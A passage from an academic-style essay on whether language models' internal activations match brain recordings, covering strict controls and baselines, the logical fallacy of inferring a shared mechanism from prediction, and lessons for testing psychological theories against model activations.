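2. Reproduce the way brain regions relate to one another, an idea that *Only Brains Align with Brains* develops for vision.
3. Lose specific predictions when Jia removed specific information from its activations.
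4. Come reasonably close to the agreement between one set of brain recordings and another.

None of the 146 combined comparisons passed. However, the result comes from one author's work on data that others had already processed. The work covers six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 comparisons come from one dataset.

The first requirement is also very demanding. Jia lists eight kinds of control, and if a model and all eight were equally good, the model would come first only one time in nine. Some of the controls also contain information about language. One resets the model's context at each sentence. Failing to beat it shows that earlier sentences add little, but the model's representation of each sentence may still matter. Jia acknowledges that strict controls can absorb real effects of language.

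Jia also checked whether the method could detect structure that was present. The method detected an artificial signal planted in the data, and in one dataset, recordings from one session passed the test of relations between regions when compared with those from another session. In a second dataset, comparisons between different people's brains failed that test, so a language model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model differs from a brain. Before any controls, only 35 of the 414 simpler prediction comparisons had a positive correlation with the recordings, so there may often have been little predictive success for the controls to account for.

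### Does good prediction imply a shared mechanism?

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks*, raise an objection that better data wouldn't remove. They examine how researchers move from a model's success to claims about the brain, and argue that the reasoning often has this form:

1. If a model works as the brain does, it will predict brain activity.
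2. The model predicts brain activity.
3. Therefore, the model works as the brain does.

This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The conclusion can be false even if the first two statements are true, because something else may explain the prediction. For example, a timetable predicts when trains will arrive without working the way a train does.

The same dispute has arisen in research on reasoning. One team found that the amount of text models write while working through a problem predicts how long people take to solve it, and concluded that models and people reason similarly. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that this conclusion assumes a causal link that the correlation doesn't establish.

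Scientists rarely prove theories by deduction, but a successful prediction can support a shared mechanism if that success would have been less likely without one. Schrimpf and colleagues, for instance, present their findings as evidence rather than proof, and look for patterns across many models instead of relying on one high score.

This reply answers the logical objection, but the strength of the evidence then depends on how often a model with a different mechanism would score just as well. The results above suggest this happens fairly often. A baseline with no words in it matched GPT2-XL, length and position explained the score of an untrained network, and networks with the wrong design sometimes scored higher than the right one. Better splits and controls rule out some of these alternatives, which makes a high score stronger evidence. But the controls so far have mostly tested whether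 the fit goes beyond simple features of the text, and two systems could both represent grammar and meaning yet compute them in different ways.

### Lessons for comparing psychological theories

Several of these problems could also affect comparisons of theories. Holding out related items together matters whenever many items are derived from one example, as in Reblitz-Richardson's moral sentences, because otherwise a probe may succeed by recognizing the example.

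Simple baselines are just as useful. Before crediting a model with a theory's structure, researchers could check how much of the fit comes from sentence length or fixed word vectors. Hollowell's measurement on the embedding table is one such baseline. Researchers should also report results for both averaged activations and the last word's activations, because the choice between them changed the ranking of models on the passages so much.

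The difficulty of telling convolutional networks from transformers suggests that researchers should also test several versions of each psychological theory. A theory is usually more like a type of network than a single design, because researchers can turn it into a similarity matrix in more than one way. If the versions of one theory differ more in fit than the two theories do, which theory fits better may depend on the versions researchers chose.

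The similarity measure identified the right design more reliably than regression did, which is encouraging because most comparisons of theories also use similarities. But that test used thousands of images, whereas six moral foundations give only 15 pairs.

Some problems with brain scores largely disappear when the data come from a language model. Researchers can run each item separately, so that one response doesn't affect the next, and record activations without scanner noise. The choice of items and any human ratings still add uncertainty. A theory's predicted matrix also has few adjustable weights, or none, while a regression that predicts brain recordings from GPT2-XL's activations has 1,600 for each brain region. In one of the passage experiments, that was more than four times the number of sentences, enough for an ordinary regression to fit the training recordings perfectly. Researchers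 can also steer a language model, which is much harder to do with a person.

A language model's training text may describe the social science theory being tested, so the theory could have helped shape the activations it is used to predict. Brain scores mostly avoid this problem. The people in the scanner hadn't learned to process language from GPT2-XL, so the hypothesis had no part in producing the data. Holding out sentences doesn't solve the problem for language models, because the training text would already have influenced the activations for every sentence, including the held-out ones.
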